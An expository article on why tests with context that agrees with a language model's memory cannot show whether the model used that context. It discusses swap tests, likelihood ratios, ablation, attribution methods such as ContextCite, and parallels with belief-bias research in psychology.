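# Why evaluations with agreeing context cannot show whether a model read it

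## What is context use, and where else can an answer come from?

A language model can draw its answer to a question from text supplied with the question or from what it learned in training. *Context use* means that the content of the supplied text helped produce the answer. Suppose a user gives a model the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", asks for the capital of France, and gets the answer "Paris". We can't tell from this answer alone whether the model used the sentence, because almost any model would answer "Paris" without it.

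### Memory and context

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, the numbers (usually billions of them) that developers set through training. During training, an automatic procedure runs the model on an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to bring its predictions closer to the real continuations. Sentences that link France with Paris are common in that text, and weights that predict them well also produce "Paris" when somebody asks for the capital of France, without anyone having entered that fact directly. Researchers call whatever a model can supply in this way its *parametric knowledge*, or *memory*.

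An experiment in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) illustrates how much a model's memory depends on its training text. The researchers trained some models on ordinary text and others on anonymized text, then asked them factual questions with no passage to consult. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, a model with three billion weights got 39.7% right after ordinary training, while its counterpart trained on anonymized text got 1.9%.

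*Context* is whatever a person or a piece of software supplies to the model along with the question, such as a passage, a set of documents, a few worked examples, a reference answer for grading, or an image. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what happens when context and memory disagree, also counts the earlier turns of a conversation. Context affects the answer at hand but doesn't change the model's weights, so the model starts the next conversation without it.

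People supply context because a model's memory has gaps and goes out of date. A company's internal files and last week's news were probably never in the training text. Augenstein (2026) points out in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that retraining a model to add them is expensive. The common alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds documents that seem relevant to the question and places them in the prompt, the text that the model receives. People who use RAG assume that the model will then draw on those documents.

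### Closed-book and open-book tests

Researchers test what a model has in memory by asking it questions without giving it any context. The term "closed-book question answering" comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which describes models fine-tuned to answer factual questions from the question alone. *Closed-book accuracy* is the share of questions a model gets right without context, and *open-book accuracy* is the share it gets right with the context in the prompt.

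*NanoKnow* (2026) tests nanochat, a family of small models, with and without a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The larger models had higher closed-book accuracy. Every model improved a great deal with the passage, but the relative improvement shrank as the models grew. The more questions a model can answer from memory, the less a passage can raise its accuracy.

A question that a model answers correctly closed-book is a *known item* for that model. Known items differ between models. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) first questioned each model and discarded the questions it could not answer. This left 3,001 usable examples from one collection for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1,801 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A test that treats the same items as known for every model will therefore mislabel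 some of them.

A correct closed-book answer does not prove that the fact is in memory, since the model may have guessed. Cheng and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with "unknown" among the options, but a lucky guess would still count as knowledge. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes a more demanding check, in which the model answers three questions about each fact and the label depends on both its single most probable answer to each question and randomly sampled answers. Even then, the model may not have one settled answer in memory. Xu and colleagues describe models that answer the same question differently when it is reworded, which they attribute to inconsistencies in the training text.

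### Context that agrees, conflicts or does neither

*Agreeing context* supports the answer the model would give without it, *conflicting context* supports a different answer, and *irrelevant context* supports no answer to the question. For example, if a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" without context, then "The capital of France is Paris" agrees, "The capital of France is Lyon" conflicts, and "France has a coast on the Atlantic" is irrelevant. Researchers often make a conflicting passage by replacing the answer in a real passage with another one, then check whether the model's answer changes too (a *swap test*).

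Cheng and colleagues include a complementary kind of context, which fits none of these descriptions. In their example, the model receives the sentence "Z-man was born on earth" and has to name the shape of the planet where Z-man was born. To answer correctly, the model normally needs the sentence to identify the planet and its memory to supply the shape.

All these labels describe how a passage relates to one model's memory, not whether the passage is true. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) gives the example of the baseball player Juan Soto. A model whose training text ended in 2024 may place Soto with the San Diego Padres, so a correct passage reporting that he joined the New York Mets in 2025 conflicts with its memory. Similarly, a false passage agrees with a model that has the same false belief in its weights. Benchmarks such as *CUB* (2025) label a passage "gold" if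 it contains the right answer, so "gold" does not mean "agreeing". The same gold passage may repeat what a large model already has in memory and give a small model something new.

Xu and colleagues call a clash between a passage and a model's memory a *context-memory conflict*. They call disagreement among passages *inter-context conflict* and inconsistency within memory *intra-memory conflict*. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) adopts this division and studies context-memory conflict. The survey by Xu and colleagues has no term for cases where the passage and memory agree, as in the Paris example.

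### Four things that "the model read it" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model has read a text if the text changed the model's internal state. Before a model produces any output, it turns the prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. Adding the sentence about Paris changes those numbers, but so would adding a sentence about the Atlantic coast. We can infer little about the answer from such a change, even when the relevant information is plainly present inside the model. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) used probes, which are small programs trained to extract a particular piece of information from activations. The probes could locate the crucial information within a long context, yet the models often failed to use that information in their answers.

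A stronger claim is that the text helped to produce the answer, which is called context use. In the Paris example, something in the sentence, most obviously the word "Paris", would have contributed to the answer "Paris". The claim is about the cause of one particular answer, and the sentence need not be the only cause.

That claim is not equivalent to a third one, that the answer would have been different without the text. The reason is an old problem in the philosophy of causation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies it to the study of neural networks, using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it. If something were a cause only when the bottle would not have shattered without it, neither rock would be a cause, which is hard to accept.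 Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. In a variant called *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

The model's memory and the sentence about Paris can be related in the same way as the two rocks. Suppose the model copied "Paris" from the sentence, but would have answered "Paris" from memory if the sentence had been missing. Then the sentence produced the answer even though the answer did not depend on it.

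The analogy is limited because Mueller writes about parts inside a network, such as individual neurons, and does not discuss passages competing with memory. In 2024 Mueller also noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, and that causes inside a network often add up, so each has a measurable effect. Something similar may hold for context. If the sentence raises the probability of "Paris" from, say, 97% to 99%, the printed word stays the same, but a finer measurement could detect the sentence's effect. That effect may be small, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) warns that knowledge in the weights can mask the observable effect of a piece of context.

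An answer can also depend on the text without coming from it. For example, a system may be instructed to decline any question that arrives without a document. It would then refuse to answer if the sentence about Paris were removed. But when the sentence is present, the name may still come from memory, and any other document might have led to the same answer.

The last meaning is *adoption*, where the model follows the text against its own memory. The original example cannot show adoption, because the sentence and the model's memory give the same city. If the sentence is changed to "The capital of France is Lyon", a model that answers "Lyon" has adopted the context, and it is hard to see where else it would have got that answer. A model that answers "Paris" has not adopted the context, but it may have either made no use of the sentence or processed it and still answered from memory. If it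 replies that the passage gives Lyon but the capital is really Paris, the sentence has clearly affected the reply, even though the model has not adopted it.

### Two senses of "faithful"

Researchers often discuss these matters as *faithfulness*, a word with two senses. Some call an answer faithful if the context supports it, others only if it came from the context. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) separate the two senses for citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that statement. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or already had it in memory and attached a document that matched, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

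Earlier work used "faithfulness" for the match between a statement and the document cited for it. Wallat and colleagues call that match correctness, and they reserve "faithful" for a citation to a document that the system retrieved, that supports the statement, and that had a causal effect on the statement. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, also use the word in this causal sense, and start from the observation that a system can give the right answer and cite a source it did not use.

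The same split appears under other names. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found two research communities using the word "attribution" for different things. *Corroborative* attribution finds sources that support an output. *Contributive* attribution finds sources that influenced it, which in that paper are mainly training documents. *ContextCite* (2024) applies the distinction to text in the prompt, and points out that a model can misinterpret a fact there and produce a false statement from it. Suppose a memo reports that a meeting moved from Paris to Lyon, and a model, asked where the meeting took place, answers "Paris". Nothing in the memo supports the answer, but the answer very likely came from the memo. Support and context use can therefore each occur without the other.

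Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, expect a faithful model to answer strictly from the context and to decline when the context is insufficient. If a model has only the sentence about the Atlantic coast and still answers "Paris", they count the correct answer as a fault, which they call internal knowledge leakage. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness to the supplied context from correctness about the world. A model that adopts "Lyon" from a false passage is faithful but incorrect.

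Because "faithful" covers so much, two narrower terms replace it here. *Support* means that the answer agrees with the context, wherever the answer came from. *Context use* still means that the content of the context helped to produce the answer. Anyone with the passage and the answer can check support by comparing them, but context use depends on how the model produced the answer.

### Why the difference matters

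A system that ignores its documents can appear to work as long as they agree with what the model remembers. Wallat and colleagues tested seven models closed-book, without giving them any documents. They asked about facts that stay fixed, such as birthplaces and native languages, and about 2,380 facts that had changed during 2025, such as which team an athlete plays for. Each model got between 34% and 57% of the stable facts right, but only between 4% and 12% of the changed ones. Wallat and colleagues suspect that even those correct answers about changed facts came from guesses and from changes announced before the training text ended.

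A system would get these scores if it always retrieved the right documents but never used them. It would often be right about where Juan Soto was born but usually wrong about which team he plays for, even though the correct answer would be in the prompt.

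## Why does a right answer tell us nothing when the evidence agrees with the model's memory?

A right answer is evidence that a model used a passage only if the model would have been less likely to give that answer otherwise. When the passage agrees with the model's memory, the model will probably answer correctly whether or not it uses the passage, so we learn almost nothing from a right answer about whether it came from the passage or from memory.

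### The likelihood ratio

This argument rests on the law of likelihood, under which an observation supports hypothesis A over hypothesis B if it is more probable when A is true than when B is true. The *likelihood ratio* is the observation's probability under A divided by its probability under B. A ratio of 1 favors neither hypothesis, and the evidence gets stronger as the ratio moves away from 1 in either direction.

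Suppose that on a known item the model either takes its answer from the passage or ignores the passage and answers from memory, and that we initially think these equally likely. Suppose also that it would be right with probability 0.95 if it used the passage, because it sometimes misreads, and 0.98 if it used memory. The likelihood ratio of a right answer is then 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, so a right answer lowers the probability that the model used the passage only from 50% to about 49%.

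According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, the strength of evidence depends on the relative size of two probabilities, not on the absolute size of either. So although we would expect a right answer from a model that reads the context, its value as evidence of reading depends on how likely a model that relies on memory is to give the same answer.

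Now suppose a researcher changes the passage so that it gives Lyon as the capital of France. A model that reads and follows the passage might answer "Lyon" with probability 0.90, and a model that ignores it with probability 0.01. The answer "Lyon" is then 90 times as likely from a model that used the passage, so someone who began with even odds should be about 99% confident after seeing it that the model did. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) labels each answer by its source using prompts of this kind, which contradict what the model learned in training.

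Asking more questions with agreeing passages helps little unless we know precisely how accurate a reading model and a remembering model would be. If the probabilities of a right answer were exactly 0.95 and 0.98, a long enough test could separate the hypotheses, because a reading model would make mistakes on 5% of items and a remembering model on only 2%. But nobody knows these figures so precisely, and the hypothesis that the model reads the passage does not imply an accuracy of 0.95 rather than 0.98. The swap test works with much rougher guesses. If the probability of answering "Lyon" were 0.70 for a reading model and 0.05 for a remembering model, the ratio would still be 14.

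The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the classical school of statistics, associated with Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, rejects the law of likelihood. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) discusses a narrower objection by Hacking, that the same likelihood ratio may not represent the same amount of evidence in different applications. Neither objection makes the test with agreeing passages informative. A classical statistician would say that a test has no power to separate two hypotheses if it gives the same results under both.

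### Two models with the same scores

Suppose two models are given 1,000 questions, each with a passage that contains the right answer. Without the passages, both models would answer the same 700 questions correctly and decline to answer the other 300. One model always takes its answer from the passage. The other, a gap-filler, answers from memory when it can and reads the passage only when it can't.

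| | Always reads | Gap-filler |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without passages | 700 | 700 |
| Right answers with the original passages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Original answers after a swap | 0 | 700 |
| Substitute answers after a swap | 1,000 | 300 |
| Memorization ratio | 0 | 0.70 |

Both models score 70% closed-book and 100% open-book, and they give the same answer to every question in both tests, so no analysis of those answers could tell them apart. They answer differently only when someone replaces the answers in the passages.

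The last row gives the *memorization ratio*, a common summary of a swap test. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), following *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), defines it as the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substitute answers, ignoring all other answers. The ratio depends on the choice of questions. On the 700 known items alone, the gap-filler would have a ratio of 1, and on the other 300 both models would have a ratio of 0. A low ratio can therefore mean that the original answers were never in the model's memory, a problem the 2024 paper also points out.

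Real models can differ in a similar way. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models about news events, giving them a true passage in one condition and a passage with a planted false answer in another. Of 1,825 questions about events before the models' training cutoffs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini and o4-mini answered 1,091 and 1,139 correctly without a passage. With true passages, their accuracies were 84.2% and 85.8%. Although these scores are similar, GPT-4.1-Mini adopted the planted answer on 74.1% of the items it knew, and o4-mini on only 21.9%.

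o4-mini may have read the false passages and rejected them rather than ignored them, because the prompt told the models to give the answer they believed correct if the passage contradicted their knowledge. Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that told the models to check the passage but use it as the primary basis for the answer. With that prompt, o4-mini's adoption rate on known items rose by 60.4 percentage points. If a model adopts the substitute answer in the swap test, that is strong evidence that it read the passage, but otherwise the result is ambiguous, as *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) also points out.

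### How many answers have an undetermined source?

Suppose a model scores 70% closed-book and 90% open-book on 100 questions. The context may account for more than 20 of the right answers, and memory for fewer than 70, because the passages may also have led the model to get some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. Let *x* be the number of those questions. Since the model made only 10 mistakes with the passages, *x* lies between 0 and 10.

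The model then answered 70 − *x* questions correctly both ways, which is between 60 and 70, and 20 + *x* correctly only with the context, which is between 20 and 30. The questions it got right both ways make up 67% to 78% of its 90 right open-book answers, and we can't tell the source of those answers. Someone who had kept the model's answer to each question could count *x* exactly, but that would only show how many answers have an unknown source.

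If *C* is closed-book accuracy and *O* is open-book accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right both ways is at least *C* + *O* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *C* and *O*. For o4-mini on the older news events, that share is between 48% and 62% of all questions, or between 56% and 73% of its right answers with true passages.

A model can rely heavily on context that adds little to its accuracy. *RARE* (2026) reports that retrieval raised accuracy on general Wikipedia questions by only 7.12 points, because the model already knew much of what the documents contained. The paper also looked at questions that the model could answer without documents but for which the search had missed some of the evidence. The model got only 9.6% of the Wikipedia questions in this group right, because it usually declined to answer. So it relied heavily on the documents even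 for questions it could answer from memory.

*Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) takes another approach, sorting questions by whether the retrieved documents contain all the evidence needed, because a model with relevant prior knowledge can answer correctly even when some evidence is missing. Right answers given without the full evidence show some of what memory or guessing contributes. But when the evidence is complete and the model also knows the answer, a right answer still doesn't show whether the model used the documents.

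### When a right answer is informative

The argument so far concerns questions whose answers the model already knows. If a model does not know the answer, a right answer with a passage is good evidence that it used the passage. Lai and Huang also asked about events after the models' training cutoffs. The six models answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of these questions correctly without passages, and between 71.6% and 86.9% with true passages. The score for o4-mini rose from 10.0% to 86.2%, so it must have answered at least 76% of the questions correctly only when given the passage.

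*HealthContradict* (2025), a test of biomedical questions, includes a measure that covers only the questions a model answers wrongly without context. It calculates the share of these that the model still gets wrong when given correct context. A high share means that the model often fails to benefit from the context. A low share suggests that the model uses the context for these questions, but doesn't show whether it does so for questions it can already answer. A model that used the passage only when it didn't know the answer would do perfectly on this measure.

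Even on known items, the calculation assumes that the model remembers as well with a passage in the prompt as without one, which is often false. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) took questions that two models had answered correctly closed-book, then gave the models a broken context and permission to use their own knowledge. They answered only 66% and 68% correctly. Replacing 0.98 with 0.67 in the calculation raises the likelihood ratio to about 1.4, which is still weak evidence. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a larger effect from Cheng and colleagues, whose models disregarded their trained answers in over 60% of cases when given a passage, even an irrelevant one. A recall rate of 0.40 would make the ratio about 2.4.

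At the extreme, a model may refuse to answer from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that scored 83.7% closed-book. When told to answer only from the context and given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 attempts. The closed-book test had to use a different instruction, so the comparison is not exact. If this model answers correctly when given a relevant passage, the passage almost certainly made a difference.

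It is less clear what difference a relevant passage makes. It might supply the answer, or it might only prompt the model to answer from memory instead of abstaining. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) found that models were more likely to give an answer from the text if it matched their memory, even when the surrounding words meant that the text did not assert it. For example, a model might answer "Paris" after reading a sentence that denies that Paris is the capital of France. An off-topic passage doesn't mention the remembered answer, so a test with off-topic passages cannot rule out that the relevant passage only prompted the model to answer from memory.

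Other parts of a reply can also indicate its source. If a model repeats an unusual phrase from the passage, the passage probably influenced its wording, unless the same text was in its training data. But the model may still have recalled the answer and borrowed only the phrase. A detail the model could not have known, such as a private invoice number, is stronger evidence because it shows that the model used that part of the document, though the rest of the reply may have come from memory. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) found such mixtures of context and memory in models' open-ended answers on topics where the two agreed. When the prompt told the models to use only the context, very little from memory remained.

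A change in confidence is another possible clue. *LLM Microscope* (2025) asks models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and predicts that correct context will raise it more than irrelevant context. Such a rise on an item the model already knew would suggest that the passage's content had affected the model. It would not show that the answer came from the passage, because a person can also become more confident in a remembered answer after seeing it confirmed. If the model was already 98% confident, the lack of a visible rise would mean little.

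### The same problem in the psychology of reasoning

Psychologists faced a similar difficulty when they studied whether people reason logically or just accept what they already believe. They often used syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Someone who accepts a valid syllogism with a believable conclusion may have followed the logic or may just have agreed with the conclusion.

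Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, criticized an earlier experiment by Revlin and Leirer for this reason. Its premises were that no U.S. governors belong to a certain club and that some Arabian sheiks do. It follows that some Arabian sheiks are not U.S. governors. Revlin and Leirer treated this as a conflict between logic and belief, but the logical conclusion is also obviously true, so people who chose it had not necessarily set their beliefs aside.

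Evans and colleagues instead had each participant judge arguments with all four combinations of validity and believability. One valid argument was roughly this: no cigarettes are cheap, some addictive things are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. To make an invalid argument with the same believable conclusion, they swapped the terms in the premises: no addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap. These premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette, so the conclusion does not follow.

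In the first experiment, 24 students accepted 92% of both the valid and the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The result for valid arguments alone would have looked like good reasoning. When the conclusions were unbelievable, the students accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones, so logic clearly had some influence there. In two further experiments, participants did accept more valid than invalid arguments with believable conclusions, 86% against 66% and 91% against 67%. Researchers could detect the influence of belief only by including arguments in which logic and belief conflict.

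The gap-filler also has a counterpart in this research. Evans and colleagues considered whether people accept a conclusion uncritically when they agree with it and check the logic only when they disagree. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues) calls this the selective scrutiny account. Evans and colleagues found only weak evidence for it in 1983. When participants thought aloud, they talked about the conclusion without mentioning the premises on 43% of the problems with believable conclusions and 38% of those with unbelievable ones. Evans and colleagues considered this difference too small to explain their results. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes a later challenge, that the apparent effect of belief on people's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments may be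 an artifact of the statistical methods.

Psychologists also use pairs of such problems to score individuals. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* counts a response as biased if the person gets a problem wrong when logic and belief conflict but gets the matching problem right when they agree. Zhang and colleagues test language models on pairs for a similar reason, asking the same question once with sufficient context and once without it. They argue that scoring each case separately does not show whether a model changes its behavior when the context changes.

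*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* has since applied the 1983 design to language models, as did a 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains that the organizers lowered a system's score according to how much its accuracy varied with the validity and plausibility of the arguments. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a set of 960 syllogisms balanced across the four combinations of validity and plausibility. On such a set, a system that ignored the logic and called every believable conclusion valid and every unbelievable one invalid would get 480 right, all of them cases where logic and belief agree.

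## What does taking the context away show?

The simplest way to check whether a model needs its context is to remove the context and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the missing text made a difference. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the text, but it may still have used it when it was there. Removing the context is therefore a good test of whether a benchmark requires reading, but it can't reliably show whether a model read the context it was given.

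### Asking the question without the passage

In 2018, many published reading tests came without any figure for how well a program could do without reading. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, supplied such figures for five benchmarks. They trained a model on each benchmark in the normal way, then again with meaningless passages, so that only the questions could help, and again with randomly assigned questions, so that only the passages could help. Some of their results were:

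| Benchmark | Normal | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What (news) | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN (news) | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia), word-overlap score | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

The Children's Book Test gives a model twenty sentences from a story and asks for a missing word in the next sentence. When that word was a verb, the model did slightly better without a usable story than with one. The fifth benchmark, bAbI, consists of 20 tasks built from short computer-generated stories. On one task, the model reached 91% accuracy with the questions alone, compared with 93% after normal training. On 14 of the 20 tasks, it scored above 50% with the passages alone.

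We can learn more from these results about the benchmarks than about the models. If the question alone is enough to choose the missing verb, a high score on those items can't show that any model read the story. But the question-only model was a separate copy trained on different data, so its high score doesn't show that the normally trained copy ignored its passages. A large gap between the two copies' scores is better evidence about the normally trained one. On CNN, where the benchmark's makers had replaced names with anonymous labels, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 25.6%, which is hard to explain unless the normally trained model was using the articles.

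Closed-book scores also go out of date. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD unusually well designed because the question-only score was so low. But their model could only answer by selecting words from a passage, and in the question-only version the right words were mixed with random ones. A model that writes its own answers doesn't have this handicap, and the ordinarily trained model in *Knowledgeless Language Models* got 39.7% right with no passage.

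Models can answer some questions from memory even in benchmarks designed to test web search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a test of six models on four such benchmarks and other hard question sets, with all search tools switched off and four attempts per question. The share of questions with at least one correct attempt ranged from 20% to 62% across models and benchmarks, and averaged 39%. Four attempts leave room for lucky guesses, so these figures probably overstate what the models would reliably answer from memory. On a new set of 335 questions that depend on facts from the preceding 90 days, every model scored below 2% without search.

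Other benchmarks have a lower baseline. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) has 2,250 questions about a collection of 800 PDF documents. Six models that saw only the questions answered between 9.1% and 15.2% of them correctly, or 11.2% on average. The paper attributes about 3 points of this to chance on yes/no and two-choice questions and the other 8 to memorized facts. With the documents, models could exceed 80%, and the paper credits the difference of about 70 points to "genuine comprehension". The documents must have made the difference on about that share of questions. For the questions that a model could also answer without them, the comparison doesn't show where the answer came from.

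Researchers can also use a closed-book test to filter out questions that models can answer without the context. For *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long case files, three models attempted all 1,604 questions without the files, and the researchers removed the 190 that at least two models answered correctly. This removed the most obvious cases but not all of them. Questions that only one model answered correctly stayed in, and the models may have withheld answers they would give under other instructions, because they were told to abstain unless they were confident.

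### Replacing the passage with a random one

Removing a passage also makes the prompt shorter and often requires different instructions. Replacing it with a random passage keeps the form of the prompt and removes only the relevant content.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tried this on their own system, which then led the public leaderboard for ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions that call for paragraph-long answers. The system searched Wikipedia for relevant paragraphs and wrote its answers with those paragraphs as context. When Krishna and colleagues substituted random Wikipedia paragraphs, the system's score on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with human answers, fell only from 24.42 to 24.20.

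ROUGE-L is a crude measure. Krishna and colleagues found that repeating the question five times scored 20.0, while an established retrieval system scored 16.1. They therefore also asked people to compare the answers. With one setting of the system, people preferred the answers based on retrieved paragraphs in 40% of comparisons and those based on random paragraphs in 33%. With another setting, they preferred the answers based on random paragraphs, by 37% to 31%. The judges did respond to quality, since they preferred human answers to the system's by 68% to 14% with the first setting and by 72% to 17% with the second.

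So a system could lead this leaderboard with almost no help from its documents. This is partly because the benchmark's held-out questions overlap with its training questions. In a sample of 300 held-out questions, 81% had a paraphrase among the training questions, so the system could have learned suitable answers in advance.

The equal scores leave it unclear whether the system used its documents, because it could have used the relevant paragraphs when it had them and relied on memory when it didn't. If so, the answers written with those paragraphs should overlap with them more than the other answers do. Krishna and colleagues counted the nouns and numbers in each answer that appeared in the retrieved paragraphs but not in the question. The share was 34.4% when the system had those paragraphs and 31.7% when it had random ones instead. This small difference is better evidence than the equal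 scores that the system made little use of its documents, because it reflects what the system wrote when it had the relevant ones.

### Deleting only the answer

A more precise check is to delete only the sentence that answers the question. Suppose a short text about France mentions its coast, capital and currency, and a researcher deletes the sentence about the capital. When asked for the capital, a model instructed to answer only from the text should reply that the text does not name it.

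If the model still answers "Paris", the answer came from memory or a guess, and the model didn't follow its instructions. If it replies that the text doesn't give the answer, it has probably examined the text, but a model that declines every question would reply the same way. The researcher also needs to test the model on the intact text. A model that answers "Paris" with the sentence and declines without it has responded to the sentence, though the sentence may only have prompted it to answer from memory.

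*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses matched versions of this kind. Each question comes with five passages whose evidence is good, degraded, missing or misleading, and the model has to state whether it is answering or abstaining. Abstaining is correct when the evidence is missing. The test is valid only if the altered passages have the intended content, so the researchers audited 200 of the degraded sets. All of these should still have been answerable, but the researchers judged 4% of them insufficient. When evidence is deleted, the check is whether the question has become unanswerable, because another sentence may still give the answer or allow the model to work it out.

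The scoring categories in *AbstentionBench* (2025) are too broad for a test of context use. The benchmark tests whether models decline questions they can't properly answer, and it uses a second model to classify the replies. Under its instructions, "I don't know" and "I am not sure" count as abstentions, as do replies that point out a problem in the question. But "I don't know" describes the model's knowledge, and it is false if the model knows the answer. A reply that the text doesn't give the answer is more useful, and a model that adds "but it is Paris" has distinguished the text from its memory better than one that just declines.

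### Why an unchanged answer proves little

All these checks test whether the answer would have been the same without the context. That test works badly when an outcome is overdetermined, as when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and either rock alone would have broken it.

The previous section imagined two models, one that always reads the passage and a gap-filler. If we take away the passages for the 700 questions they can answer from memory, both models still answer all 700 correctly. Concluding from this that the passages had gone unused would be correct for the gap-filler but wrong for the model that always reads, on all 700 questions.

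A model that reads the passage when it has one may switch to memory when the passage is removed. The run without the passage therefore shows that the model can rely on memory, but not that it did so when the passage was there.

We could hold back Billy's rock and see whether Suzy's breaks the bottle alone. The equivalent test here would remove the fact from the model's weights and see whether the passage alone produces the answer. Deleting text from the prompt doesn't do this, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

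### Methods that score passages by deleting them

This problem affects tools that try to identify which parts of the context led to an answer. The simplest, leave-one-out, calculates the probability of the model's original answer with the full context, then recalculates it with one passage or sentence deleted. The deleted text's score is the drop in the logarithm of the probability. The method restores that text before deleting the next passage or sentence.

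Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.99 with the sentence about the capital and 0.97 without it. The drop in the natural logarithm is about 0.02. Now suppose a memo contains an invoice number the model could not have known, and deleting it lowers the probability of the right number from 0.99 to 0.01. The drop is about 4.6, more than 200 times as large. Yet the model may have copied both answers from the context in the same way.

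*ContextCite* describes a cheaper method for long contexts, which works as follows:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Make a number of shortened contexts, often 32, by keeping or dropping each sentence at random with equal probability.
3. Calculate how probable the original answer is with each shortened context, and convert each probability *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
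4. Fit an equation that predicts these values by adding up a weight for each sentence present. The fitting procedure favors equations in which most weights are zero.
5. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

In one example with 98 sentences of context, leave-one-out would have needed a separate calculation for each sentence, while *ContextCite* used 32 in total. It can use fewer because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. The conversion in step 3 also makes small effects on near-certain answers easier to see. In the converted units, deleting the sentence about Paris causes a drop of 1.1 and deleting the invoice number causes a drop of 9.2, so the difference is smaller than before the conversion but still large.

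The method assumes that if part of the context led to an answer, removing it should substantially affect that answer. This assumption fails when the answer is overdetermined, and the paper acknowledges two such cases. A supporting sentence can get a low score if the model already knows the fact and doesn't rely on the context. The equation can also fail when many sentences contain the same information, because the answer may change only when all of them are removed. The first warning should also cover models that know the fact but still rely on the context. The sentence can get a low score there too, because the model can answer from memory once the sentence is removed.

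Trinh, Zhu and Szyller tested this problem in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by changing what models had in their weights. They trained a copy of each of three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then gave each original model and its trained copy the same 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from another collection left out of this training. This let them compare a passage's scores before and after the model was trained on its content.

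They tested four methods, including *ContextCite*, and measured how closely each method's ranking of the passages for the original model matched its ranking for the copy. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and agreement at the top counts most. For the three methods that measure changes in the probability of the answer, scores generally fell after the extra training. The fourth method, TokenShapley, uses the model's internal activations, and its scores changed only slightly.

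Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that contributes to an answer still contributes when the model has also memorized its content, so a faithful method should rank the passages the same way. This goes too far if the trained copy relied less on those passages, because its scores should then change. The experiment does show that a low score has at least two possible explanations. The passage may be irrelevant, or its content may also be in the weights.

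They also tested whether the scores could tell these cases apart. For questions that only the trained copy could answer without context, they used each method's scores to label every passage as coming from the training collection or from the other one. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the methods was designed for this task, and the labels record where a passage came from, not how the model produced its answer. A passage can also be in the training text without the model being able to recall it. *NanoKnow* gave models answer passages from their own training data, and the models' accuracy on one set of questions still roughly doubled. Even so, a result this close to chance gives no reason to think that deletion scores can show whether an answer came from context or memory.

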